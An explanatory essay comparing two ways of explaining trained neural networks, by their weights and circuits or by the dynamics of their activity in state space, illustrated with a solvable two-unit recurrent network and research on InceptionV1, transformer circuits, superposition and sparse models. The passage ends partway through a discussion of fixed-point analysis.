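# Explaining trained neural networks by their connections or by the dynamics of their activity

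## Weights, activity and state space

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple units. Rather than writing its behaviour by hand, engineers run the network on many examples, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the strengths of the links between units until the outputs are mostly right. The result is a long list of numbers, and anyone with the file can read them all, run the network, and record what every unit does at every step.

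A complete description of a trained network is therefore easy to get, but having one does not guarantee that anyone can explain how the network reaches an output. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) know every weight and operation of an image classifier but still cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers can measure, copy and manipulate the insides of language models to a degree that is impossible with brains, yet they agree on little about how to interpret what they find.

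Even small networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, published a set of tiny networks as a challenge to the field. One of them has 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, with 95.3% accuracy. *AlgZoo*, ARC's post announcing the set, reports that the researchers do not fully understand this network despite substantial effort. The largest one they "more-or-less" understand has 32 weights.

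Some people try to explain a trained network by its connections, that is, by which units affect which and how strongly. Others study its activity, treating the network as a system that moves from state to state, as a physicist would treat a pendulum. A more pessimistic group holds that people can understand only the training process, not the network it produces. Still others start from the weights and derive the dynamics of the activity mathematically. The disagreement is easiest to follow in a network that can be solved by hand, such as one with two units.

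### Units, weights and activations

Each unit holds a number, its activation. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit, the sender, affects another, the receiver. An active sender excites the receiver if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The receiver's activation depends on the sum of the effects from all its senders. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while activations change with every input and, in some networks, from moment to moment. A network's connectivity is the pattern of links between its units, together with their weights.

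Some units receive the input and others produce the output. The units in between form one or more hidden layers. Most of the difficulty in explaining a network lies in these layers, because nothing outside the network determines in advance what a hidden unit's activation represents.

In a feedforward network activity runs one way, from the input through the hidden layers to the output. The same input produces the same output every time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out, so a network of this kind has no short-term memory. In a recurrent network the hidden units feed back on themselves or on one another. Present activity then depends partly on past activity, and it can carry on after the input has stopped. (Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are feedforward in the computation of each new word; the word then joins the input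 for the next.)

A common equation for a recurrent network is

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + input

where x is the list of activations, one per hidden unit, and dx/dt is the rate at which they are changing. The term −x is a leak: with nothing else acting on it, every unit drifts back to zero. The function tanh squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. It is close to x itself when x is small and flattens out when x is large. W is the table of weights from hidden units to hidden units, so W tanh(x) is the total that each unit receives from the rest of the hidden layer. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, the paper that began the present line of work on trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems, use the same equation but allow other squashing functions.

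Once training has fixed W, this equation determines everything that the hidden layer will do with any input from any starting state.

### Two units that inhibit each other

Take two units, A and B, with activations a and b. Each inhibits the other with a weight of −1.5, and neither has a connection to itself. Without input the equation becomes

da/dt = −a − 1.5 tanh(b)

db/dt = −b − 1.5 tanh(a)

The state space of this network is a plane with a on one axis and b on the other. A network with a thousand hidden units would have a state space with a thousand axes. The activity at any moment is a point in the plane, and the point traces a trajectory as the activity changes. The two equations give a direction and a speed at every point, so a field of arrows drawn across the plane shows where a trajectory will go from any starting point.

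The places to look at first are the fixed points, where both rates are zero and the activity stays as it is. The origin is one of them: with a and b both at zero, neither unit pushes the other. Would the activity stay there after a small nudge? For small activations tanh(a) is nearly equal to a, and the equations simplify to da/dt = −a − 1.5b and db/dt = −b − 1.5a. Subtracting one from the other gives the behaviour of the difference between the units, and adding them gives the behaviour of their sum:

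d(a − b)/dt = 0.5 (a − b)

d(a + b)/dt = −2.5 (a + b)

At a growth rate of +0.5, any small gap between the units widens by about 65% per unit of time. Over the same time, the decay rate of −2.5 shrinks whatever the units have in common to about a twelfth. This fixed point is a saddle, meaning that it attracts activity along some directions and repels it along others.

Because tanh flattens, the gap stops widening where the leak and the inhibition balance, at a = −1.5 tanh(b) and b = −1.5 tanh(a). Setting b = −a gives a = 1.5 tanh(a), which holds at a ≈ 1.29 because tanh(1.29) is about 0.86 and 1.5 times 0.86 is 1.29. So the network also has fixed points at about (1.29, −1.29) and (−1.29, 1.29), and it has no others. The rates at these two points, calculated as before, are negative in every direction. The points are therefore attractors, meaning that activity returns to them after a small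 push.

| Fixed point (a, b) | Rate along the difference | Rate along the sum | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +0.5 | −2.5 | saddle |
| (1.29, −1.29) | −0.6 | −1.4 | attractor |
| (−1.29, 1.29) | −0.6 | −1.4 | attractor |

Sussillo and Barak argue that saddles play a large part in how trained networks work. A saddle with a single unstable direction can gather trajectories from a large region of state space and send each to one of two attractors. The origin is such a saddle here. The common part of a and b decays quickly, while their difference grows slowly, and the sign of the difference determines which attractor the trajectory reaches. The diagonal a = b separates the two outcomes.

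Nobody can find the fixed points of a network with hundreds of units by hand, so Sussillo and Barak use a computer to search for states where the activity stops or nearly stops, and then calculate the rates around each one. The method has lasted, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the same two steps.

### One memory, two accounts

This network can store one bit. Let its output be tanh(a) − tanh(b), which is about +1.7 at one attractor and −1.7 at the other. A short, strong positive input to A sends the output to +1.7, where it stays after the input ends. The same input to B switches it to −1.7.

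One answer is a connectivity explanation, which accounts for the behaviour by which units are connected and how strongly. When A is positive, it pushes B down. Once B is negative, the inhibitory weight from B to A pushes A up, because a negative activation times a negative weight is positive. The two inhibitory connections therefore form a positive feedback loop. Near zero, a small change sent once around the loop comes back multiplied by (−1.5) × (−1.5) = 2.25. This is more than 1, which is enough to overcome the leak, so whichever unit is ahead when the input ends stays ahead. The flattening of tanh sets the level at which the growth stops.

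The other answer is a dynamical explanation, which can leave out the individual connections. State space contains two attractors, with the diagonal as the border between them. An input moves the point that represents the activity, and when the input ends, the point moves to the attractor on its side of the border. The stored bit is the side the point is on, so an input has to carry the point across the border to flip it. Suppose the activity is at (1.29, −1.29) and B receives an input of 3. The point needs about 0.9 units of time to reach the border, so the activity returns to where it started if the input stops after half a unit, and the bit flips if the input lasts a full unit.

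The two accounts are useful for different questions. The map of state space helps in working out how long a pulse must last, because it shows the border that the activity has to cross. The list of connections does not show this border, but it is the better guide to what happens when a connection is cut. Setting the weight from B to A to zero reduces the equation for A to da/dt = −a. A then decays to zero whatever B does, and without input from A, B decays to zero too. The origin is now the only fixed point and has become an attractor, so the effect of every pulse fades and the network no longer has a memory. No one could predict this from the map of the intact network alone, because the map shows the joint effect of all the weights without separating out the contribution of each.

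A wiring diagram that shows only which unit inhibits which cannot show whether the network has a memory. Weakening both weights to −0.75 leaves the diagram unchanged but removes the memory, because the difference between the units now changes at a rate of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and shrinks to zero. The memory appears at a strength of 1, and similar networks have the same threshold. *Estimates on the domain of validity for Lyapunov-Schmidt reduction* (Gupta, Bizyaeva and Banavar, 2024) studies a pair of units in which tanh acts after the weights, and there too the origin loses its stability and two stable states appear once the coupling passes 1. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves the same threshold for a single unit that excites itself, which serves as a long-lasting memory cell in larger artificial networks.

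Explanations based on connections and explanations based on dynamics come from the same equation, so they cannot contradict each other if both are correct. For a network of two units, it is easy to give both. But a network of a thousand hidden units can have a million weights among them and a state space with too many dimensions to draw. Any explanation of it must leave out most of the detail, and one based on connections will leave out different things from one based on trajectories.

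### What would count as understanding

A trained network can be described by its connections or by how its activity changes over time. Does either description amount to an understanding of how the network works, and by what standard should we judge that?

Description, prediction, explanation and understanding are distinct. A description states what is there, as the two weights and the equation above do. A prediction states what will happen in a given case, and can be made by any means, including running the network. An explanation states why something happens by identifying what it depends on, so that one can also say what would have happened if those things had been different. Understanding is a person's grasp of an explanation, good enough to work out roughly what will happen in a new case without running the network.

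In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) take that last condition from Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a physical theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. They argue that if simulating a brain circuit in full detail were the only way to predict behaviour, hardly anyone would claim to understand how the brain produces it. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) adopts a similar criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt and repeats his caution that what scientists can foresee without exact calculation depends on their skills and background.

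The two-unit network passes this test easily, because anyone who has followed the threshold argument can tell that weights of −3 will hold a bit and weights of −0.5 will not. It is less clear how much this proves, since a network this small would meet almost any standard.

ARC also requires an explanation of a trained network to yield an estimate of how well the network performs, deduced from the network's structure without trying out examples. Its researchers have done this for a network with two hidden units and ten weights that picks out the smaller of two numbers. They used the signs and sizes of the weights to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured.

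People have tried to explain the 432-weight network in both ways, but neither camp is satisfied so far. ARC's researchers worked from the weights and could interpret five of the sixteen hidden units. They showed, for example, that one unit approximately holds the largest number that came before the latest one. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections to be interpreted this way. Martin Keane, who took up the challenge on the discussion forum LessWrong, described how the hidden state moves along a spiral and how the output weights convert its angle into a position in the sequence. Keane was not sure that his analysis was what ARC had asked for, and ARC's own interpretation of the weights does not yield the figure of 95.3% either.

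## The case for explaining a network by its connections

People who explain a network by its connections argue from the fact that the weights are the same for every input. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the approach, who compares the weights to a compiled program and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. Neel Nanda, another researcher in the field, used the same analogy in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, likening the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. In this analogy, activations are the values of the program's variables during one run. Recording them gives information about the recorded runs, whereas the program determines what happens in every run, including those nobody has tried.

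A trained network's activity also depends causally on its weights but does not change them, so any pattern in the activity comes from the weights and the input. ARC derived an error rate from ten weights, which shows what explaining a network by its connections can achieve. In neuroscience, the similar Sherringtonian view explains behaviour by cells and the connections between them.

The weights determine what a network does on every run, but that doesn't make them readable. The same is true of a compiled program, which hardly anyone can follow. So the case depends on whether people can turn the weights into something they can use.

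Researchers tried to explain networks by their connections almost as soon as they could train hidden layers. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. They drew the weights into six hidden units as grids of rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with larger rectangles for larger weights. One unit distinguished the English people from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family, although none of this information was explicit in the input.

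Those drawings are easy to read because every weight in them starts at an input unit that stands for a named person. One layer deeper, a weight joins two hidden units, and a value of +0.3 can't be interpreted until someone has worked out what both units respond to.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying it unit by unit and even weight by weight, for thousands of hours if necessary. They claimed that its hidden units, or in some cases combinations of them, represent features that people can understand, and that the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand.

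Their best-studied example is a family of ten units in an early layer called 3b. All ten respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so every unit has many copies, one for each position in the image, all sharing the same weights. The connection from one unit to another is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

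Before reading any weights, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) had to establish what the units respond to. In *Curve Detectors*, they used optimisation to generate images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, and this produced curves every time. When they rotated photographs, the next unit in the family started responding as the previous one stopped. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

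Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the ten units had responded to them. The patches that excited the unit strongly were nearly all curves in the right orientation. Those that excited it weakly were more mixed, and far more common. Weighted by response strength, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the unit's output. The authors attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because a closer look at what had excited the unit often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed.

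Once the units are labelled, the weights between them can be interpreted. The layer before 3b contains simpler curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights links each of these to each detector in 3b. Where the two units have the same preferred orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later unit detects, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit therefore becomes active when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. Where the two units have opposite preferred orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits the later unit. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one detector in the family to the next.

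The rest of the explanation comes from following the connections back to the image. Rabiza recounts that the researchers labelled the units in the first five convolutional layers, grouped them into families, and drew a schematic of how each family builds on earlier ones. The first families are Gabor filters, which respond to edges in a particular direction. These combine into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and finally into the ten units in 3b.

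### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Explanations of this kind are easy to make up, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested theirs by using it to rebuild the circuit. They took a blank network and set its weights with a short program that implemented the description, without copying values from InceptionV1. The reconstruction covers hundreds of units over five layers, and Nanda, in *200 COP in MI*, puts the size of the circuit at roughly 50,000 weights.

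A person can describe 50,000 weights briefly only because they are repetitive. The ten detectors are rotated copies of one design, and many of the line and edge detectors that feed them are also rotated copies of each other. Anyone who understands one copy can understand the others with little extra effort, which cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

When shown the same artificial curves as the trained units, the hand-built units approximated their responses across a range of radii and orientations. According to Nanda, putting the hand-built units into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" restores its original performance. The hand-built units are less robust than the originals to changes in colour and texture, so the description leaves out whatever provides that robustness.

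This is good evidence that the description captures the main algorithm, because a misreading of the weights would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. But a reconstruction can succeed on smooth artificial curves even if the original does something extra on other images, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. The trained units are also fragile. In the experiments with drawn curves, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature shifted the response by several standard deviations. One can predict these jumps from the full set of weights, but not from the description of the units as curve detectors.

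A second circuit in InceptionV1 supports the approach with a different kind of test. Over several layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other, as units A and B do in the two-unit network, except that here activity only runs forward and nothing is stored. Both pathways excite a later unit, which responds to heads facing either way. Based on these weights, removing the detector for right-facing heads should hurt the recognition of animals that face right but not the others. When the researchers removed it, the network misclassified animals facing right.

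Olah and colleagues regard predictions of this kind as the main scientific merit of circuits. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do, and that prediction can be proved wrong. Reaching this understanding can be slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months, though they add that the main function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance.

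### Attention heads as products of matrices

Weights are harder to interpret by eye in language models than in image models, because a word has no shape that could show up in a grid of weights. But much of a transformer is linear, so its matrices can be multiplied together and studied without any input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to analyse very small transformers with one or two layers.

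A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers using an embedding matrix, W_E. An attention head then moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Two of the four matrices that define the head, W_Q and W_K, determine how strongly a position attends to each earlier position. The other two, W_V and W_O, determine what the head passes on from the positions it attends to. A final matrix, W_U, turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

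Suppose the model has one layer, and leave aside information about position. If each token t is a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, two products of matrices describe the head:

how strongly token t attends to an earlier token s: tᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) s

what attending to s does to the scores of the next token: (W_U W_O W_V W_E) s

Each product in parentheses is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. But the entries are far from independent, because the rank of a product cannot exceed the width of its narrowest matrix. A head that works internally with 64 numbers gives tables of rank 64 at most.

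The tables explain some odd mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models learn rules such as "if *keep* came earlier and the present word is *in*, predict *mind*", and a similar rule for "*keep* … *at* *bay*". In a head that handles both phrases, *in* and *at* both attend to *keep*, and attending to *keep* raises the scores of both *mind* and *bay*. The second table has no entry for the present word, so the same head must also push the model towards "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", whatever the input text. Proponents of this view mean conclusions like this when they say that weights cover untried inputs.

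With two layers, heads can work together. One head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in the second layer then attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and raises the score of the token at those positions. If *Ada Lovelace* occurred earlier and *Ada* appears again, the pair raises the score of *Lovelace*. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. They saw the matching in the product of the two heads' matrices, where a token's entry for itself is large and its entries for other tokens are mostly small. Since the matching does not depend on the particular token, the mechanism should also work on nonsense, and it does continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

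These models are a favourable case because they lack the layers of ordinary hidden units that hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Those layers apply a nonlinear function between their weight matrices, so one cannot simply multiply the matrices together. Even in the small models, the share of attention that a token receives depends on the scores of every other token in the text. The tables give a head's tendencies, and a reader still has to combine them for any given sentence.

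### Units with several meanings

The curve detectors are a convenient case because each unit detects one feature, whereas many other units respond to several unrelated ones. One unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three share a visual property, and found that the unit responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. They call such units polysemantic. If a unit that responds to five features is connected to another that responds to five, a single weight covers 25 possible links between features, and one cannot tell from its value which of them matter.

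The main objection to explaining networks by their raw weights is that a great many units respond to several unrelated things. For example, InceptionV1 has a unit that responds almost exclusively to cars, and is excited by windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. Its weights to the next layer spread the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition. They suggest that it saves units, since dogs and cars rarely appear together and later layers can usually distinguish them.

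Two units are enough to see how this works. A layer of two units has room for only two features if each feature needs a unit to itself. Instead, let three features correspond to three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

first feature: (1, 0)

second feature: (−0.5, 0.87)

third feature: (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature means multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative totals with zero makes the reading exactly right. If the first two features occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each of those features reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together. A layer with hundreds of units has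 a very large number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

If this layer is connected to another that also packs three features into two units, there are four weights between the layers but nine possible links between features. Each weight contributes to all the links that involve its two units, so inspecting the weights one at a time doesn't reveal the links. But someone who knows the features' directions can easily compute the strength of any one link by multiplying the first feature's direction by the weight matrix and measuring how far the result points along the second feature's direction. Superposition is therefore a problem for explanations that take units as their parts, but the network might still be explained by connections between features.

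The directions are hard to find. The most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns them from recorded activations, so the resulting account depends on which inputs the researchers used and loses part of the advantage of explaining the network by its weights.

This kind of analysis changes even the account of the curve detectors. The ten units leave gaps in the range of orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues noticed and partly explained by other units that respond to two orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that do not coincide with single units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the units and these additional features are fragments of a continuous ring in the layer's activation space, where position on the ring represents the curve's orientation. Its method groups several directions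 into a block, and a single block covers the whole ring.

The paper also explains why some curve units respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which had been a puzzle. An orientation θ can be encoded by cos θ and sin θ, which repeat after a full turn. The layer also contains an encoding by cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which repeat after half a turn, and these units use that second encoding.

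If this is right, the hand-built circuit still works, and the rotating pattern in its weights is what we would expect from a ring. But the list of parts was wrong, or at least arbitrary, because it included ten detectors instead of a single variable.

### Layers without the troublesome nonlinearity

One reply to the objection is to change the architecture so that the weights are easier to analyse. Because of the nonlinear function in an ordinary hidden unit, how much effect one input has depends on all the others, so there is no fixed table of which inputs work together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a layer that lacks this function. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

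h = (w · x)(v · x)

where x is the input and w and v are the unit's two lists of weights. Multiplying out gives a sum over pairs of inputs, each pair with its own fixed coefficient. The same holds for any weighted combination of hidden units, so every output of the layer has a table of coefficients, B, that states exactly how each pair of inputs contributes:

output = xᵀ B x

The table B depends only on the weights, but it may be large. To simplify it, one can always make it symmetric without changing the output, and then break it into independent patterns, its eigenvectors. The output is then a sum of squares, each multiplied by a positive or negative number. Each square measures how well the input matches one pattern.

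Take a layer with two inputs and a single unit that multiplies them. Its output is x₁x₂, which can also be written as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The first pattern is agreement between the inputs, which raises the output, and the second is disagreement, which lowers it. The rewriting achieves little here because the original was already simple. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the equivalent tables have hundreds of rows, and Pearce and colleagues found that a few patterns account for most of what each table does. Many of these patterns look like strokes of the digit. In overfitted models, the patterns contained visible noise. Working from the weights alone, Pearce and colleagues also used the patterns to design changes to the image that make a classifier err.

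That last result matters most for the argument because it is a prediction about images outside the training data. However, someone must choose which output of the layer to explain before there is a table for it. The choice is obvious for digits, but in a small language model Pearce and colleagues had to use sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions. Stacking layers also complicates the algebra, because the number of inputs multiplied together doubles with each layer, from four with two bilinear layers to eight with three. Pearce and colleagues report performance competitive with ordinary layers, so the architecture is a practical option for new models. But it does not explain existing models, whose layers contain the nonlinear functions that bilinear layers leave out.

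### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained network as it is and looks for better parts than single weights. It aims to write the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which carries out one piece of the computation and may involve many units.

Any network allows countless such sums. The two-unit network has the weight matrix

W = [0, −1.5; −1.5, 0]

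where a semicolon separates the rows. One way to split it gives each connection its own component:

W = [0, −1.5; 0, 0] + [0, 0; −1.5, 0]

Another split is

W = [0.75, −0.75; −0.75, 0.75] + [−0.75, −0.75; −0.75, −0.75]

In this version, one component amplifies only the difference between the two activations, and the other suppresses only what they have in common. The first split matches the account of two units that inhibit each other, and the second matches the account of a saddle with one growing and one shrinking direction. Both sums are exact, so a researcher needs a further criterion to prefer one of them.

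Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three criteria for splitting a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights. For any input, a small number of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each component should also be as simple as possible, as measured by something close to its rank. To find components that meet all three criteria, an optimisation procedure estimates which components mattered for each input, runs the network with only those, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original.

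This version was slow and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) revised it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They build every weight matrix from components of rank one, each of which reads activity along one direction and writes along another. A component therefore has the form u vᵀ, where v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes. For each input x, a small auxiliary network estimates the importance g of every component as a number between 0 and 1. The procedure then multiplies the component by a factor

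m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. A component with importance 0 gets a random strength, and the network's output should stay the same whatever that strength is. This is a stricter test than deleting the component outright, because two components that happen to cancel each other would pass if both disappeared together but fail when they shrink by different amounts.

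Leaving out some refinements, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = ‖W − Σ u vᵀ‖² + a · (change in output) + b · Σ gᵖ

The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. The second penalises any change in the output when the random factors are applied. The third penalises importance, so that the procedure marks as few components as possible as important on each input. The constants a, b and p set the balance between the three terms.

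Both methods recover the known structure of toy networks. In one network, five features share two hidden units, and decomposition finds one component for each feature even though no unit is dedicated to any of them. This directly addresses the objection from superposition, because the components are parts of the weights and are meaningful even though individual weights are not.

Success on toy networks is weak evidence for the method, which also depends on data more than it appears to. The importance g depends on the input, so the search for components uses a set of inputs, and nothing makes it isolate a mechanism that the network doesn't use on any of them. A decomposition found on ordinary text could easily miss a mechanism that only rare text triggers. Because the components add up to all the weights, the missed mechanism is still included, but mixed in with others. Researchers at least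 know that the account should be complete, which they couldn't know from recorded activations.

### Training networks with few connections

A more drastic approach is to train a network whose weights are mostly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on computer code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one feature over many units.

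To measure whether this helps, the researchers devised simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well, then counted the remaining connections. On average, these circuits are about 16 times smaller than those the same procedure finds in ordinary, dense models with similar performance on text prediction.

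The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one unit becomes active for any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts. From this description, a reader can predict the effect of cutting the second unit's connection to the head. The head will still find the opening mark but will no longer copy the value that shows whether it was single or double.

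A small circuit might be sufficient for a task even though the full network hardly uses it. So the researchers also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. Performance on the task collapsed, which shows that the network has no adequate substitute. Adding connections can make the circuits as accurate as one likes, so the figure of 16 depends on how much accuracy the researchers demand. A complete account of even a simple behaviour would be larger than these small circuits.

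For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits clearer but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal ability, which makes the method impractical for building leading commercial models.

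A successor paper from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights in the sparse code model and in two small models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense. For comparison, it also examines Pythia-70m, a public dense model with about 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models. The paper's overall figure for sparse models also counts the zero weights, on the grounds that a missing connection is trivially interpretable. That is a fair way to count, but the fraction among nonzero weights is the one that bears on the old objection. All these models are tiny by current standards. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 2,500 times as many parameters as Pythia-70m.

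For dense models that have already been trained, Leo Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside the dense one. They also train linear maps, which they call bridges, to translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. The sparse model and bridges are trained so that a computation that switches back and forth between the two models still predicts text well. If this works, a researcher could find a circuit in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model through a bridge. They describe their results as preliminary. The method's success would also depend on the two models computing in the same way between the bridges, which matching activations at each layer does not by itself guarantee.

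## The case for explaining a network by the dynamics of its activity

Most of the effort in explaining a network by its connections goes into the first step, finding parts that have a meaning. People who explain a network by its activity can skip this step. They treat the state of the whole hidden layer as a single point and study where it moves, where it settles and what changes its path. They don't need to interpret individual units, so a unit that responds to several unrelated things isn't a problem for them.

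The case for dynamics is strongest for behaviour that takes time, such as remembering, weighing evidence or keeping a rhythm. A list of weights does not show these directly, so one has to work out the trajectory that activity follows as it passes repeatedly through the same weights.

### Sherrington and Hopfield

Some of the arguments come from neuroscience, where the same dispute exists. Sherringtonians expect to explain thought by the connections between nerve cells, as Charles Sherrington explained reflexes. Hopfieldians explain thought by movement within state spaces, or by the transformation of one state space into another. They are named after John Hopfield, who showed in 1982 how a network can store memories as attractors.

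Hopfieldians and Sherringtonians agree that single cells and whole populations both matter, but they disagree about which belongs at the first level of explanation. When a ball breaks a window, the ball's speed and hardness are the first-level explanation. The throw is at the second level because it explains the speed. Hopfieldians put attractors and trajectories at the first level and the wiring at the second. Sherringtonians put the wiring first, but they can accept patterns in population activity as long as specific connections account for them.

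One Hopfieldian argument is that assigning a separate cell to each combination of conditions would take too many cells. A single cell can fire only when exactly one of two others, A and B, is active if A has a weight of −1, B has a weight of +1, and the cell fires whenever the total is more than 0.5 away from zero. When A and B are both active, they cancel. But every further combination needs its own cell, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as conditions are added. A population whose cells respond to mixtures of conditions avoids this problem if its activity can vary in enough independent ways, which is a property of the population that no single cell has. Recordings from monkeys doing a memory task fit this account, since the population's activity varied in fewer independent ways on trials that the monkeys got wrong.

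Hopfieldians also argue that their view is more general. One can describe any system of cells and connections as movement through a state space, whereas some systems may have no cell-by-cell description. This may be a good argument about brains, but it is a weak one about artificial networks, which consist of units and weights and always have an exact description in those terms. For artificial networks, Hopfieldians have to argue that the state-space description is more useful.

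One objection is that single cells often carry clear information. Grid cells, for example, fire when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. Hopfieldians reply that such cells are a by-product of how learning shapes the whole population, and that a cell's activity can correlate with something the cell doesn't compute. Another objection is that brains have very specific wiring between regions, which would be odd if the wiring were secondary. Hopfieldians reply that wiring explains the dynamics of each region, and so explains behaviour only indirectly. That is consistent, but whether wiring or dynamics is primary depends on the question, as it did for the two-unit network.

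### From clusters to fixed points

The first maps of hidden activity were static. In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds, and grouped its average hidden states by similarity. Vowels and consonants formed separate clusters. Jeffrey Elman found similar clusters for nouns and verbs in recurrent networks that predicted the next word of a sentence. He also plotted the trajectory of hidden states through each sentence. Trajectories for singular subjects stayed apart from those for plural subjects until the network reached the verb that had to agree with the subject. These plots show what information the hidden layer holds, but not what causes the activity to change from one state to the next.

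Sussillo and Barak set out to explain the movement. Write the network's equation as dx/dt = F(x), so that F gives the direction and speed of the activity at every state x. Their method begins with the quantity

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. In the two-unit network, q is about 1.4 at the state (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.02 at (1, −1), which is close to an attractor. A computer starts from some state and adjusts it to make q smaller, until q reaches zero or stops falling.

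Simpler methods find only some fixed points. Running the network forwards leads to attractors, and running it backwards leads to points that repel activity in every direction, but neither will stop at a saddle. Minimising q can find all three kinds because q depends only on speed. Each search ends at one point, so Sussillo and Barak repeat it from many states that the network passes through while doing its task.

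The next step is to approximate the network near each fixed point by a linear system. For a small displacement δ from the point,

dδ/dt ≈ J δ

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each unit's rate of change depends on each unit's activation. Its entries are the weights, each multiplied by the slope of tanh at the sending unit's activation, with 1 subtracted along the diagonal for the leak. At the origin of the two-unit network the slope is 1, so

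J = [−1, −1.5; −1.5, −1]

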